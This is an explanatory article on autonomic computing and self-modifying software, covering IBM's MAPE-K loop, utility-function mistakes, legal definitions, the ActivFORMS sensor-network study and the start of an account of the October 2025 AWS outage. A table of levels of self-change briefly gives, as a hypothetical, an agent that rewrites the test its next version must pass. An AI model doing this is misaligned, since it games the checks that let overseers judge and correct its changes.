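# Autonomic computing and software that modifies its own program

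## What autonomic computing is, and how a program can change itself

Autonomic computing is the design of computer systems that manage themselves in line with goals that people set. The name comes from the autonomic nervous system, which regulates heartbeat, digestion and temperature without conscious effort. IBM introduced the term in 2001, when its researchers feared that large computer systems were becoming too complicated for administrators to install, tune and repair by hand. In an autonomic system, software does part of that work by measuring how the system is performing, comparing the result with the goal and making adjustments.

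Legal theorists later used "autonomic" in a slightly different sense, for software that can change its own program to reach a goal better, so that its makers can no longer tell exactly how it will behave from the code they wrote. The two senses overlap, since a system that manages itself has to change something about itself. But an engineer can easily understand moving a job from one server to another and can reverse it in minutes, while a program that has rewritten part of its own code may do things that nobody has examined.

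### IBM's proposal

Paul Horn, IBM's senior vice president of research, presented the idea in a speech at Harvard in March 2001 and set it out that October in a manifesto, *Autonomic Computing*. He called complexity the most important challenge facing the industry. Some operating environments had grown past 30 million lines of code, written by more than 4,000 programmers. Horn quoted estimates that supporting a billion people and millions of businesses on the internet would take over 200 million IT workers, close to the population of the United States. Telephony had a similar problem in the 1920s, and automatic switching let the Bell System meet demand without running out of human operators. Horn wanted the same for computing, but he acknowledged the paradox that making things simpler for administrators and users would require engineers to build more complex systems and hide the complexity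 inside.

He listed eight characteristics of such a system. It keeps an inventory of its own parts, configures itself, looks for ways to run better, recovers from faults, defends itself, takes account of its surroundings, follows open standards and hides its complexity from the user.

Kephart and Chess, two of Horn's colleagues, turned the manifesto into a research programme in *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (2003), which describes four kinds of self-management. Self-configuration means that a new component registers itself and its abilities, and the rest of the system adjusts to its presence. Self-optimisation means continual tuning, which few people can do well when a database product may have hundreds of adjustable parameters. Self-healing means finding, diagnosing and repairing faults, and self-protection means defending against attacks and against failures that spread from one part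 to the next.

Kephart and Chess's main example is an accounting system that installs an upgrade of five software modules. Minutes later, automatic tests find wrong output from three of them, and the system immediately restores the old version (a rollback). A diagnostic component then uses the log files and a map of the dependencies between modules to infer which of the three caused the errors, and sends a report to a human developer. The developer writes the fix and makes the repaired module available for a later upgrade. Kephart and Chess expected people to hand over control gradually. Systems would at first only gather information for administrators, then suggest actions, and later make lower-level decisions as people came to trust them.

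### The manager and its loop

An autonomic system is built from pairs, each made up of a managed element and an autonomic manager that watches and adjusts it. The managed element may be anything from a printer or a database to a whole business. The manager works in a cycle that *A survey of Autonomic Computing* (Huebscher and McCann, 2008) calls the MAPE-K loop, after its four steps (monitor, analyse, plan, execute) and the knowledge they share.

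In the monitor step, sensors collect figures such as response time, disk use and memory use, and the manager uses them to identify situations worth attention. The analyse step determines whether anything needs to change. The plan step produces a sequence of actions, and in the execute step effectors carry out those actions on the managed element. The shared knowledge includes the administrators' policies and, often, a model of the managed element's structure.

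Lecture slides from IBM (2004) show how the loop handles a fault. An application server, the program that runs a company's web applications, emits an event record because a file it depends on is missing. The monitor step correlates such records and identifies a symptom. The analyse step uses a decision tree to find a cause that the system can treat, then picks the best correction. The plan step turns the correction into actions, in this case checking the file's path and configuring it, and the execute step issues the commands. A policy of 99.5 per cent availability between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m. guides the whole process. An engineer can read the decision tree beforehand to see every correction that the system might apply.

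According to O'Reilly's *Foundations of Autonomic Computing*, the loop usually ends by reconfiguring the managed resource, or another resource that affects it. The change may be as coarse as adding a server to a cluster or as fine as changing one value in a configuration file. Huebscher and McCann add that researchers increasingly use the word "autonomic" more strictly. A database that works out how to answer a query manages itself in a sense, but under the stricter usage it is autonomic only if it revises its plan when conditions change while the query is running.

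### Stating the goal, and elements that adapt to each other

An autonomic manager needs goals it can compute with, and administrators commonly write them in one of three ways. An action rule specifies a response to an event, such as adding servers when the response time of 95 per cent of the web servers exceeds two seconds and spare resources exist. A goal policy specifies only the acceptable result, such as a response time under two seconds, and leaves the means to the manager. It classes every outcome as good or bad, so it gives no guidance on choosing between bad outcomes when no good one is achievable. A utility function solves this problem by assigning a number to each possible outcome, so that the system can rank them. However, Kephart (2005) concedes in *Research Challenges of Autonomic Computing* that people find utility functions difficult and awkward to specify.

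Each of these forms leaves more to the software than the one before it. Kephart and Chess predicted early on that autonomic systems would greatly reduce human errors but also greatly magnify the consequences of any error people made in specifying goals. A mistyped setting on one machine harms only that machine, but a mistake in a policy affects every action that the managers derive from it. Because the policy acts indirectly, engineers will also find it hard to trace a bad action back to the line that caused it. Kephart and Chess therefore called for both correct goals and systems that behave reasonably even when the goals are wrong. They also noted that an attacker who alters a high-level policy gains far more leverage than one who breaks into an ordinary system.

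Even a sensible-looking utility function can misrepresent what an administrator wants. In *The Utility of Utility*, Kephart (2011) considers a data centre whose administrator wants to save energy on cooling without overheating the machines. A natural utility function multiplies the energy saved by a temperature score, which is 1 if every sensor reads below the limit and 0 otherwise. With ten sensors, the score is 0 whether one is over the limit or all ten are. Most administrators would much rather have one hot spot than ten, but the function ranks the two cases as equal, so a system that maximises it would gain nothing by cooling nine of the ten. Kephart replaces the sharp step with a smooth curve for each sensor. On his curve, one sensor a degree over the limit, with the rest well below it, scores about 0.12, while ten sensors a degree over score less than a billionth.

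Even with correct goals, problems can remain in a large system, because it has many managers and each forms part of the others' surroundings. The standard results about machine learning assume a single learner in an unchanging environment. When several elements learn or optimise at once, each changes the conditions that the others have just adapted to. Kephart and Chess warned that there are then "no guarantees of convergence", so the adjustments may go on for ever. They pointed to earlier work on pricebots, programs that set prices in competition with one another. If one seller's program learns the best reply to a rival's price, and the rival's program then adapts in turn, what the first program learned is out of date.

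The lack of a guarantee does not prove that these systems are unstable. Kephart reported that giving each element an ordinary algorithm designed for a single learner sometimes works, though nobody understood well when it would. In *Coordinating multiple autonomic managers to achieve specified power-performance tradeoffs*, Kephart, Chan and colleagues (2007) still called getting several managers to work towards a common goal a significant challenge, while working on a small system that processed web transactions.

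### The lawyers' use of the word

Outside engineering, "autonomic" took on its second meaning in *Bridging the Accountability Gap* (Koops, Hildebrandt and Jaquet-Chiffelle, 2010), an article about who should answer for software that acts at a distance from its owner. The article distinguishes automatic, autonomic and autonomous agents, where "agent" means anything capable of action. An automatic agent acts in a predefined manner. An autonomic agent can initiate a change in its own program to achieve a certain goal better. Koops and colleagues call its actions underdetermined because they are "not entirely predictable, not defined in a closed manner". An autonomous agent determines its own objectives and the rules it lives by. They held that this requires self-consciousness, which no machine they knew of in 2010 had.

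Engineers commonly say "autonomous" where these three would say "autonomic", and the article corrects earlier legal writers on that point. The practical distinction is therefore between automatic and autonomic. *Smart technologies*, a later essay (Hildebrandt, 2020), describes two thermostats that help illustrate it. A simple thermostat is automatic because it only switches the heating on at a threshold. A smart thermostat is a candidate for "autonomic" because it adapts its behaviour to the habits of the people in the house, though it is debatable whether learning a new timetable changes its program or only the numbers its program reads.

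The same doubt applies to most of what IBM built. Horn and his fellow engineers judged whether a system was autonomic by whether people still had to manage it, while Koops and his fellow lawyers look at whether the program changes. A manager that runs a symptom through a decision tree and corrects a file path meets only the first test. So does the configuration advisor in IBM's DB2 database, which IBM (2004) presented in a tutorial. The advisor recommends a configuration based on answers to questions such as how much memory the database may use and how many connections to expect, but its own code does not change.

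The two senses of "autonomic" overlap. Horn wrote that self-healing systems would at first follow rules from human experts and would later "begin to discover new rules on their own". He also wanted adaptive algorithms, sets of rules that use past experience to improve the rules, so in his manifesto he was already hoping for systems that would be autonomic in the lawyers' sense. Koops and colleagues elsewhere describe robots as becoming "more autonomic" when they perform more complex tasks on the basis of programmed algorithms, which doesn't require a program to change. Classifying a system therefore requires knowing what it can alter.

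### Five levels of change

The kind of self-modification that matters for reliability is a lasting change that a system makes to its own settings, structure, code, model weights or the way it changes itself. Some of these terms apply only to a kind of software that did not exist when IBM wrote its manifesto.

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict how a text continues. Its model weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that determine how it responds to an input. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a chosen set of examples, which changes the weights. The harness is the ordinary code, tools and instructions around the model. It gives the model its task, runs the commands the model writes and returns the results to it. An agent is a program that chooses and carries out steps towards a goal. Today it usually consists of a language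 model and its harness, but Tesauro, Chess and colleagues (2004), in *A Multi-Agent Systems Approach to Autonomic Computing*, already used the word for the parts of a self-managing data centre, which were ordinary Java programs.

What a system can alter about itself falls into five levels of change.

| Level of change | What the system alters | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Settings | Values that the program reads | A database raises its own share of memory |
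| Arrangement of parts | Which components run, where, and how they connect | A server moves from one application to another |
| Code | The instructions themselves | An agent edits a tool in its own harness |
| Model weights | The numbers inside a trained model | An agent fine-tunes the model that it runs on |
| Method of change | The procedure that proposes, tests or accepts changes | An agent rewrites the test that its next version must pass |

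IBM's work was mostly in the top two rows. Settings were hard to tune because there were so many of them. Kephart reckoned that a learning algorithm could not train fast enough on several hundred parameters, and that someone or something would first have to narrow them to one or two dozen. *Unity*, a 2004 report by Chess, Segal and colleagues on a prototype data centre of the same name, gives a good example of changing the arrangement of parts. The data centre stored its administrators' policies in several synchronised copies on different machines. A component called a sentinel checked that each copy still responded. When one failed, another component, the resource arbiter, chose a machine where no copy had failed before and had a new copy started there, which then fetched the current policies from the surviving copies.

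Kephart and Chess's accounting system changes its own code only by selecting and installing modules that people wrote. An agent that writes a new module itself is different, because the module can run without any person having seen it.

The rows are ordered roughly by how much a reviewer can learn by inspection. A reviewer who knows a setting's permitted range can list every value it might take. New code takes longer to review, but a programmer can read it. A reviewer can learn almost nothing about how a model will respond from reading its weights, so they have to test the model and infer the rest. If a program can also change how it modifies itself, inspecting the current method covers only the next change. The order is a poor guide to harm, because a single setting that switches off the backups can do more damage than a thousand new lines of code.

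### What "underdetermined" means

Suppose that designers fix a first program p(0), a goal, and an update rule U that turns one program into the next and favours changes that serve the goal. Write h(t) for the history of period t, meaning everything that reaches the program in that period: requests, measurements, faults, the results of its own actions. Then

p(t+1) = U(p(t), h(t)).

After two periods the program is U(U(p(0), h(0)), h(1)), and after a year it depends on p(0), U and the whole year's history. The designers know p(0) and U because they wrote them, but they do not know the history h. The program also affects h. If it gives a shop more servers, the shop responds faster and may attract more customers, which changes the demand the program must handle next. If the system can also change its update rule, the rule at time t is written U(t), and it produces both the next program and U(t+1).

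Behaviour is underdetermined when the goal and the original program alone do not determine it. Calling behaviour underdetermined can mean three different things, which require different remedies.

The most obvious problem with goals is that many programs can satisfy the same one. Horn imagined a business owner who tells the system to watch competitors and, if they are winning in some market, to adjust prices and the supply chain. A price cut of either 2 or 20 per cent would follow that instruction. A more detailed goal helps, but it loses some of the simplicity that made goals attractive.

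How a self-adjusting program changes also depends on its history, which nobody knows in advance. Two shops that install the same program may be running different programs after a month. If each day brings one of ten kinds of demand, thirty days allow 10^30 possible histories. Many of them will lead to the same program, but no tester can run them all, and specifying the goal in more detail doesn't change that. Designers can, however, restrict what U is allowed to produce, and operators can record what happened and test again after each change.

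The third claim, a mathematical one, is that no single procedure can answer certain questions about the behaviour of every possible program, such as whether it ever finishes. People can still prove things about a particular program, or about a class of programs that is simple enough. Koops and colleagues treat the first two claims as one when they describe autonomic behaviour as unpredictable and not defined in a closed manner, and their description does not depend on the third.

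### Is it only a fixed program working on data?

Self-modification can be described as a fixed program working on data, some of which are instructions. On this description, no program ever changes itself. A processor always follows the same circuit rules, and an interpreter, the program that reads code and carries it out, stays the same whatever code it reads. The equation above seems to support this description, since U stays fixed and p is only the data it processes. Even if the update rule rewrites itself, some interpreter underneath still applies it.

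The description is correct. It shows that self-modifying software does not escape the ordinary theory of computation, and that the distinction between "program" and "data" is partly a matter of choice. But it is of little use to someone who has to vouch for a system. A Python interpreter is the same whether it runs a payroll or a chess game, so a reviewer who knew every line of it would still not know whom the payroll program pays. The reviewer needs to know how much of the system's behaviour the unchanging part determines. In a system that can only divide a handful of servers between two jobs, it determines nearly everything, and the reviewer can list the possible arrangements, whereas in a system that can write arbitrary code, it allows any program the language can express. The smart thermostat is close to the first kind of system.

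The objection has a practical use. If something always stays fixed, engineers can put a limit there, such as a rule that every application keeps at least one server. The limit survives every later change, provided the system cannot access the place where it is stored.

A deterministic program can still be hard to predict. It gives the same result whenever it starts from the same state and receives the same inputs, but predicting that result requires knowing the inputs. Hildebrandt notes that even systems built wholly from logical rules may behave unforeseeably when they meet unforeseen events. Even when the inputs are known, there is sometimes no known quicker way to find the result than to run the program. A well-known example from arithmetic is the procedure that halves a number if it is even, or triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats until it reaches 1. Starting from 26, this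 takes ten steps. Starting from 27, it takes 111 steps and climbs as high as 9,232, a difference that is not apparent from the rule.

Repeatability still helps after a fault, because an investigator who has the starting state and a complete record of the inputs can replay what happened. Replay is harder for agents that contain language models. The software around the model usually picks each next piece of text by a weighted random draw, so an exact replay also requires a record of the draws.

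### Four servers

An invented example, in the style of the Unity prototype, shows how behaviour can follow from a goal without anyone specifying that behaviour. A company's web shop shares four servers with a batch job, a long calculation that no customer is waiting for. Each needs at least one server. The administrator gives each a utility function, in the same units. With one, two or three servers, the shop is worth 60, 90 or 100, and the batch job 40, 70 or 90. During a surge of customers, the shop's values become 60, 120 and 170.

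| Servers for the shop | Servers for the batch job | Total on a normal day | Total in a surge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 60 + 90 = 150 | 60 + 90 = 150 |
| 2 | 2 | **90 + 70 = 160** | 120 + 70 = 190 |
| 3 | 1 | 100 + 40 = 140 | **170 + 40 = 210** |

On a normal day the system gives the shop and the batch job two servers each. When the surge comes, it recalculates and moves one server from the batch job to the shop. It works out this move from the new demand and the administrator's two lists of values, without anyone having written an instruction to move a server. This is a mild change in the arrangement of parts, because there are only three possible arrangements and anyone can check the sums.

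The example also shows what Kephart and Chess meant about mistakes in goals. Suppose the administrator enters the batch job's values in the wrong unit, so that they read 400, 700 and 900. The best split is now one server for the shop and three for the batch job, with a total of 960, both on a normal day and in the surge. The arrangement that the company actually needs in the surge totals only 570. The shop therefore stays on one server however many customers arrive. An engineer looking for a fault in the software will not find one, because every calculation is correct.

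Unity itself worked on the same principle with more components. Its resource arbiter queried each application's manager about how well the application would do with each possible number of servers. The manager used the expected demand and a model of its own performance to estimate the response time it could reach with n servers and the best internal settings, then converted that estimate into a value V(n). The arbiter then chose the numbers n₁, n₂ and so on that maximized V₁(n₁) + V₂(n₂) + … without exceeding the servers available. It needed no information about what the applications did, so engineers could add a new one without rewriting the arbiter.

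Walsh, Tesauro and colleagues, in *Utility Functions in Autonomic Systems*, tried this with three servers shared by a simulated trading website and a batch job. The website was worth nearly 1,000 points when it answered in well under 30 milliseconds and almost nothing when it took much longer. At low demand it needed one server, and the batch job had the other two. As demand rose, the arbiter, which allocated the servers, gave the website a second one. At peak demand, even three servers could not make the website fast enough to have any value, so the arbiter gave all three to the batch job.

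This was the right choice by the figures the researchers had entered, since servers that added no value to the website could do the batch work instead. Many owners of a trading site would have refused this policy if it had been explained to them in words. Unity, unlike the invented company, did not guarantee each application a minimum. When demand fell after the peak, all three servers returned to the website. Later in the run, which lasted under ten minutes, the researchers moved the centre of the website's value curve from 30 to 40 milliseconds. Three servers were then enough to give the site some value even at the peak, so a change of ten milliseconds in the stated goal determined whether the site kept serving its customers.

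The setting was favorable. The researchers had already measured the website's performance with one, two and three servers, and they used current demand as the forecast. The arbiter also ignored any overhead from moving a server, which Chess and colleagues said is reasonable only in some environments. IBM used the method in two commercial products, one that allocated servers and one that ran applications. According to Kephart, one product had previously used missed response-time goals and the other processor cycles per second, and the new arrangement replaced both with the value of n servers. He added that the change was not really that simple, because the products had different release cycles and it had to be introduced gradually.

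## A sensor network that predicts the effect of each change before making it

In the four-server example, the manager chose among three arrangements whose values an administrator had typed in. The choice is rarely that easy, because the effect of a change usually depends on conditions that nobody controls. One solution is to simulate every possible change before making any. Danny Weyns of KU Leuven in Belgium and his colleagues developed a method of this kind, called ActivFORMS, and tried it on DeltaIoT, a network of wireless sensors on the university's campus. Researchers in this field say "self-adaptive" where IBM said "autonomic", but the manager still uses the MAPE-K loop.

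### The network and its goals

*DeltaIoT* (Iftikhar, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2017) offered the network to other researchers as a shared test case, with a simulator and a physical set-up of 25 motes that they could use remotely. A mote is a small battery-powered computer with a sensor and a radio. *ActivFORMS* (Weyns and Iftikhar, 2019) used 15 motes. Some control access to laboratories, some detect movement to tell whether a room is occupied, and some measure temperature. They send their readings in packets to a gateway, where campus security staff monitor the buildings. Motes far from the gateway send their packets through other motes, and three of them have two possible next stops.

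The network runs in cycles of nine and a half minutes. For the first eight minutes the motes send data towards the gateway, and in the remaining minute and a half the gateway sends new settings back. The manager can change the power a mote uses on each link, on a scale from 0 to 15, and how a mote with two next stops divides its packets between them, in steps of 20 per cent. These settings let it reroute some packets, but it cannot change any code.

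Radio interference and network traffic vary in ways that are hard to predict. Interference depends on the weather and nearby Wi-Fi, and traffic depends on people, since a movement sensor sends more data when a corridor is busy.

The manager has to keep average packet loss over 12 hours to at most 10 per cent and, within that limit, use as little energy as possible. The researchers later added a third goal, an average delay below about 28 seconds, which is 5 per cent of the cycle. The goals conflict. A mote's radio draws nearly twice as much current at the highest power setting as at the lowest, and the batteries should last for years. According to *DeltaIoT*, operators have traditionally either tuned such networks by hand or over-provisioned them. Over-provisioning here means every mote transmits at full power and sends a copy of each packet to every next stop it has.

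### One cycle of the loop

At the end of a cycle, the monitor step collects the noise on each link, the traffic from each mote, the current settings, and the network's recent packet loss and energy use. It enters them in the manager's model of the network. The analyse step then checks whether anything has changed enough to matter and whether the motes have the settings the manager last gave them.

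If the network needs adjusting, the manager first calculates the power for each link, using a formula that the researchers fitted to that link in field tests. It chooses the lowest power at which the signal is at least as strong as the noise. It then has to decide how three of the motes should each divide their packets between two links. Each mote has six possible splits (0–100, 20–80 and so on up to 100–0), which makes 6³ = 216 combinations.

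The manager simulates each combination many times. In each run for packet loss, a packet starts at a mote and takes one of the available links at random, with probabilities set by the split being tested. The link may drop the packet, with a probability based on the latest noise measurement. If the packet survives, it moves on to the next link, until it reaches the gateway. The share of runs that end in a loss is the predicted packet loss for that combination. A second model predicts energy use from 30 runs.

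In the plan step, the manager discards every combination with a predicted loss of 10 per cent or more and picks the remaining one that uses the least energy. In one case from Weyns and Iftikhar, the current settings had a loss of 11.3 per cent and an energy use of 12.88 coulombs (they measure energy by the electric charge that the motes draw). The manager chose a combination with a predicted loss of 9.5 per cent and energy use of 12.75 coulombs. It then listed the steps needed to change the old settings to the new ones, such as "mote 7 sends 60 per cent of its traffic over link 3", and the execute step sent them out.

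The simulations must finish within eight minutes. If time runs out, the manager uses the best acceptable combination it has found. If it has found none, it falls back on full power and duplicate packets, a failsafe that needs no prediction.

### How many simulated runs are enough

Estimating a probability from random simulated runs is called statistical model checking. It works like an opinion poll, in which a larger sample gives a smaller error. Let p be the true probability of packet loss in the model, and p̂ the share of N independent runs that end in a loss. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits the chance that the two differ by ε or more:

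P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2Nε²)

To keep that chance below some small number δ, set the right-hand side equal to δ and solve for N:

N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

At 95 per cent confidence, δ is 0.05. For an error of 0.05 (five percentage points), the formula gives ln(40)/0.005 = 737.8, so the manager needs 738 runs per setting. This number does not depend on the size of the network, although each run takes longer in a larger network.

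The number of runs is inversely proportional to ε squared, so an error five times smaller takes 25 times as many runs. Raising the confidence adds fewer runs because δ appears only inside a logarithm. Going from 95 to 99 per cent multiplies the number of runs by about 1.4. Weyns and Iftikhar timed both changes on a laptop. Cutting the error from five points to one raised the average time for one setting from 8.4 to 204 milliseconds, a factor of 24. Raising the confidence to 99 per cent instead increased the time to only 14.5 milliseconds.

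The formula usually gives more runs than are needed, because it has to hold for any p, including values near 50 per cent, where results vary most from run to run. Uppaal-SMC, the tool that ActivFORMS uses, recalculates the likely range after every run and stops as soon as it is narrow enough. In one test with a loss of about 12 per cent, it reached an error of five points at 95 per cent confidence after 175 runs. In the main experiment, the researchers set an error of one point at 90 per cent confidence. The formula would require 14,979 runs per setting for that.

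The confidence level applies to each setting separately, and the manager compares 216 settings. At 90 per cent confidence, about 22 of the estimates could be off by more than a point. The manager is also more likely to pick a misleading estimate than chance alone would suggest, because an energy-saving combination that really loses 10.5 per cent gets through if its estimate is 9.5. The planner compares the estimate itself with the limit and leaves no margin for error. By the formula, being 95 per cent sure that all 216 estimates are within five points would take 1,813 runs per setting, about two and a half times as many as for a single setting. Failing to allow for these errors matters less here than it might elsewhere, because the goal is an average over 12 hours, or 76 cycles, and one unlucky choice hardly changes that average.

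### The experiment

Weyns and Iftikhar ran the physical network for 12 hours with each of three methods: over-provisioning, ActivFORMS, and a version of the ActivFORMS loop that replaced the random runs with exhaustive verification. In exhaustive verification, a program called PRISM works through all the states of the model and calculates the probabilities instead of estimating them.

| Method | Combinations checked per cycle | Average time to adapt | Packet loss | Energy use (coulombs) |
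|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over-provisioning | None | None | 2.6% | 17.2 |
| ActivFORMS | 216 | 37 seconds | 4.9% | 12.5 |
| Exhaustive verification | About 8 | 8 minutes | 6.1% | 13.3 |

ActivFORMS used 27 per cent less energy than over-provisioning and stayed well within the limit on packet loss. In separate tests, exhaustive verification took over 17 seconds per combination. Verifying all 216 would have taken about an hour, which was too slow, so the manager had to choose from the eight or so already verified.

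Even so, choosing from eight random combinations achieved more than four fifths of the saving. Most of the benefit therefore came from not transmitting everything twice at full power, and comparing all 216 combinations added a modest amount. A simple rule for setting the power might have done nearly as well, but the experiment did not test one. It also covered only one network, and the radio conditions on the campus may have differed between runs.

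ActivFORMS lost more packets than over-provisioning did. Its goal only required packet loss to stay below 10 per cent, so the manager accepted some additional loss to save battery power. The goals at first covered only packet loss and energy use, and the manager chose settings under which the average delay was 18.6 per cent of the cycle, or nearly two minutes. That delay hardly matters for a temperature reading, but security staff may want to know sooner that someone has entered a laboratory.

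The researchers then added the delay goal without stopping the network. The delay fell until they could no longer measure it, while packet loss rose from 5.8 to 7.1 per cent and energy use rose by 2 per cent. The manager could have reduced the delay earlier with only these small increases, but reducing delay had not been one of its goals.

The manager can change the network's settings but not itself, so engineers had to add the goal. They wrote a new model that predicts delay, extended the manager to use it, checked the extended manager and loaded it while the old one was idle.

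### What the guarantee covers

ActivFORMS offers two kinds of guarantee. The first concerns the manager itself. Before installing it, engineers describe its four steps as timed automata, which are diagrams of states and transitions with clocks attached. A program then checks the diagrams against twelve properties, including that every plan the planner makes is eventually carried out and that the manager switches to its failsafe strategy if the simulations take too long. For DeltaIoT, the check took 1.55 seconds on average. The manager runs the checked diagrams directly, so no programmer can introduce mistakes by translating them into code. However, the program that runs them has been extensively tested but not formally checked, and the check on the diagrams covers only situations produced by the models that engineers used in place of the network.

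The second guarantee is the statistical one, and it is about the model. Weyns and Iftikhar say plainly that the choice of settings is only as good as the models behind it. The total error of a prediction has two parts:

|p̂ − p(world)| ≤ |p̂ − p(model)| + |p(model) − p(world)|

More simulation runs reduce the sampling error but not the error in the model. Suppose the model predicts a packet loss of 8 per cent for a setting, but a new Wi-Fi transmitter has raised the real figure to 14. With 738 runs, the manager will probably get an estimate between 3 and 13 per cent. With a million runs, it will get almost exactly 8, which is still about 6 percentage points too low.

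Some of these errors correct themselves. The manager measures noise and traffic again in each cycle, so it will take the new transmitter into account within about ten minutes. This is why Weyns and Iftikhar require conditions to change much more slowly than the manager adapts. An error in the structure of the model lasts longer. If damp makes a mote's radio fail in a way that the model has no variable for, new noise measurements will not correct the model. The failsafe may not help either, because the manager uses it only when the model predicts that every setting will fail, and the model may wrongly predict that some setting will work.

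The method can also miss rare events, which Weyns and Iftikhar exclude from its scope. An event that happens once in 10,000 runs has a 93 per cent chance of not appearing in a sample of 738 runs. Missing it is acceptable if the event is a lost temperature reading, but a fault that disables the whole network could be just as rare.

Within these limits, the guarantee is useful because it is specific. A reviewer can see the assumed noise, the permitted error and the confidence level, and can compare the previous night's predictions with the actual losses. A manager can produce such a guarantee every nine and a half minutes, although it is far weaker than a mathematical proof that a change will help.

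### What industry does

Few companies seem to work this way. Weyns, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Adaptation in Industry*, surveyed practitioners in 21 countries and received 184 answers, 100 of them from people who had worked with a self-adaptive system. The researchers found respondents through their own professional networks, so that share is a poor estimate for the industry as a whole, but the descriptions of the systems are informative.

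Auto-scaling, which adds or removes computers as demand changes, was the most common kind of adaptation, with 33 mentions. To decide when to adapt, 18 of the 100 respondents used some form of data analysis, 16 compared a measurement with a threshold, and 12 used learning, mostly machine learning. Some respondents wrote their own rules after watching what happened. Model checking is not among the categories of analysis that Weyns and colleagues drew from the answers. To act on the results, respondents mostly used standard cloud products such as Kubernetes, which starts, stops and restarts programs across many machines.

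Companies seem to trust self-adaptive systems largely because people stay involved. Only 19 of the 100 respondents said most of their self-adaptive systems were fully automated, while 31 described theirs as semi-automated and 47 had a mixture. One chose "other" and wrote "fully-automated till first incident". Twelve described systems in which people make or approve the changes, including one at a mine where an engineer must approve the tool's results before anyone acts on them. Another respondent's team used simple scripts to restore the previous version whenever a new one failed.

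This preference is reasonable because a threshold rule needs no model of the system, and when an auto-scaler adds a server too many, the company loses a little money and can remove the server. ActivFORMS requires somebody to build and maintain a model for each goal. Weyns and Iftikhar provide reusable templates, but 84 per cent of the code in DeltaIoT's manager was still specific to that network. The effort makes more sense where a bad setting does more harm than it would in a rented data centre.

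### Learning and language models inside the loop

Simulating every combination also becomes impractical as networks grow. In Weyns and Iftikhar's networks, every five additional motes multiply the number of combinations by six. Simulating the 1,296 combinations for 20 motes takes 3.6 minutes, but the 7,776 for 25 motes would take 26 minutes, and the limit is eight. Accepting an error of five points instead of one, and a rougher estimate of energy use, cuts the time for 25 motes to six and a half minutes, but adding another five motes would push it over the limit again.

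Several researchers have therefore added machine learning. *Reducing Large Adaptation Spaces in Self-Adaptive Systems Using Machine Learning* (2023), a typical example, uses a learned model to narrow down DeltaIoT's options. *Deep Learning for Effective and Efficient Reduction of Large Adaptation Spaces* (2022) combines a learning module of this kind with a verifier. In such a design, the guarantee for each setting that reaches the verifier is as good as before, but there is no longer any assurance that the best setting was considered, because the learner may have discarded it.

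A learner can also go out of date when the effects of the available settings no longer match those it was trained on. *Dealing with Drift of Adaptation Spaces in Learning-based Self-Adaptive Systems* (2022) is about this problem.

A program can also learn which adaptations to make. *Learning Recovery Strategies for Dynamic Self-healing in Reactive Systems* (2024) tested this by removing DeltaIoT's prescribed adaptations from the simulator and letting a program learn its own by trial and error over 96 steps. The program found the same strategies that had been removed. This is encouraging, but it is evidence only about the conditions in that simulator, and it gives no error bound for situations the program has not met.

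More recent work uses language models. *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2025), a survey and research roadmap, uses the MAPE-K loop to sort the literature, and *POLARIS* (2025) explores reasoning by several agents as a way to build self-adaptive systems. The effect on the guarantee depends on what the language model does. If it only suggests settings, and the manager simulates each one before applying it, the formula for N still holds, because it does not depend on where a suggestion came from. The manager does need to limit the number of attempts. At 95 per cent confidence per setting, the formula no longer guarantees anything about a batch of 20 as a whole, since 20 × 0.05 = 1. If engineers fix the limit beforehand, only 2,120 runs per setting are enough to keep 95 per cent confidence across a thousand suggestions.

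If the language model writes the simulation, the arithmetic is still correct, but somebody has to check that the simulation resembles the network. If the language model approves a change without a simulation, there is no p̂ or N, and so no statistical guarantee. Engineers can still measure how often such approvals have been right, but that rate may not hold under new conditions or for the next version of the model.

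In other projects, the language model is the system being managed. *CALM* (2026) applies self-adaptation to routing requests in systems built from small language models, to maintain quality of service. *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (2025) applies the loop to improving AI agents. A manager can still measure and predict response time and cost, much like delay and energy in DeltaIoT, but the quality of an answer is harder. A few noise measurements on a radio link give a usable estimate of the chance of losing a packet, but nobody has a comparable formula for the chance that a language model will answer the next question wrongly.

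## The Amazon cloud outage of October 2025

The manager of the campus sensor network works alone, and a bad choice may lose some packets or waste battery power. Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computers and software over the internet, relies on many automatic managers whose actions affect one another. On the night of 19 October 2025, one of them deleted the internet address of DynamoDB, a database service, in AWS's largest region, in northern Virginia, and could not restore it. The failure spread to other services over the next 14 and a half hours. Gergely Orosz reported in *What caused the large AWS outage?* that the messaging app Signal stopped working, British taxpayers could not reach the tax office's website, and owners of one brand of internet-connected mattress could not use them.

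### The Planner and the Enactors

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates the name of a website or online service into the numerical address that a computer needs to connect to it. Jacobson explained in *What is DNS?* (2025) that the affected servers were still running during the outage, but other computers could not look up their addresses.

DynamoDB's domain name must point to hundreds of load balancers, machines that spread incoming requests over the servers behind them. This set keeps changing as machines fail and AWS adds hardware. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), services like DynamoDB maintain hundreds of thousands of DNS records for this purpose, and two kinds of program keep DynamoDB's records up to date.

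The DNS Planner monitors the load balancers and periodically writes a plan, a text file that lists which load balancers should receive traffic for each of DynamoDB's addresses and in what proportions. (DynamoDB has several addresses in a region, including one for customers who must meet a US government encryption standard.) The DNS Enactor applies the plan by changing the records in Route 53, AWS's DNS service. AWS runs three Enactors that do the same work, each in a separate group of data centres, so that updates continue if one group fails.

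Craig Howard, an engineer on DynamoDB, gave more detail in a conference talk that Kazuya transcribed in *AWS re:Invent 2025*. For each plan, an Enactor builds a complete new set of records and then points the public address at it. The older sets stay for a while so engineers can go back to one by changing a single record. Because every plan adds records, an Enactor that has finished applying a plan deletes much older plans. An Enactor must also hold an address's lock while it changes that address. If the lock is taken, it waits and tries again.

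Together, the programs form a MAPE-K loop. The Planner monitors the load balancers, analyses their capacity and writes the plan, and the Enactors execute it. The shared knowledge is the stored plans and the Route 53 records, which include the locks and show which plan is in use. The fault arose in the execute step, where three programs were changing this shared knowledge.

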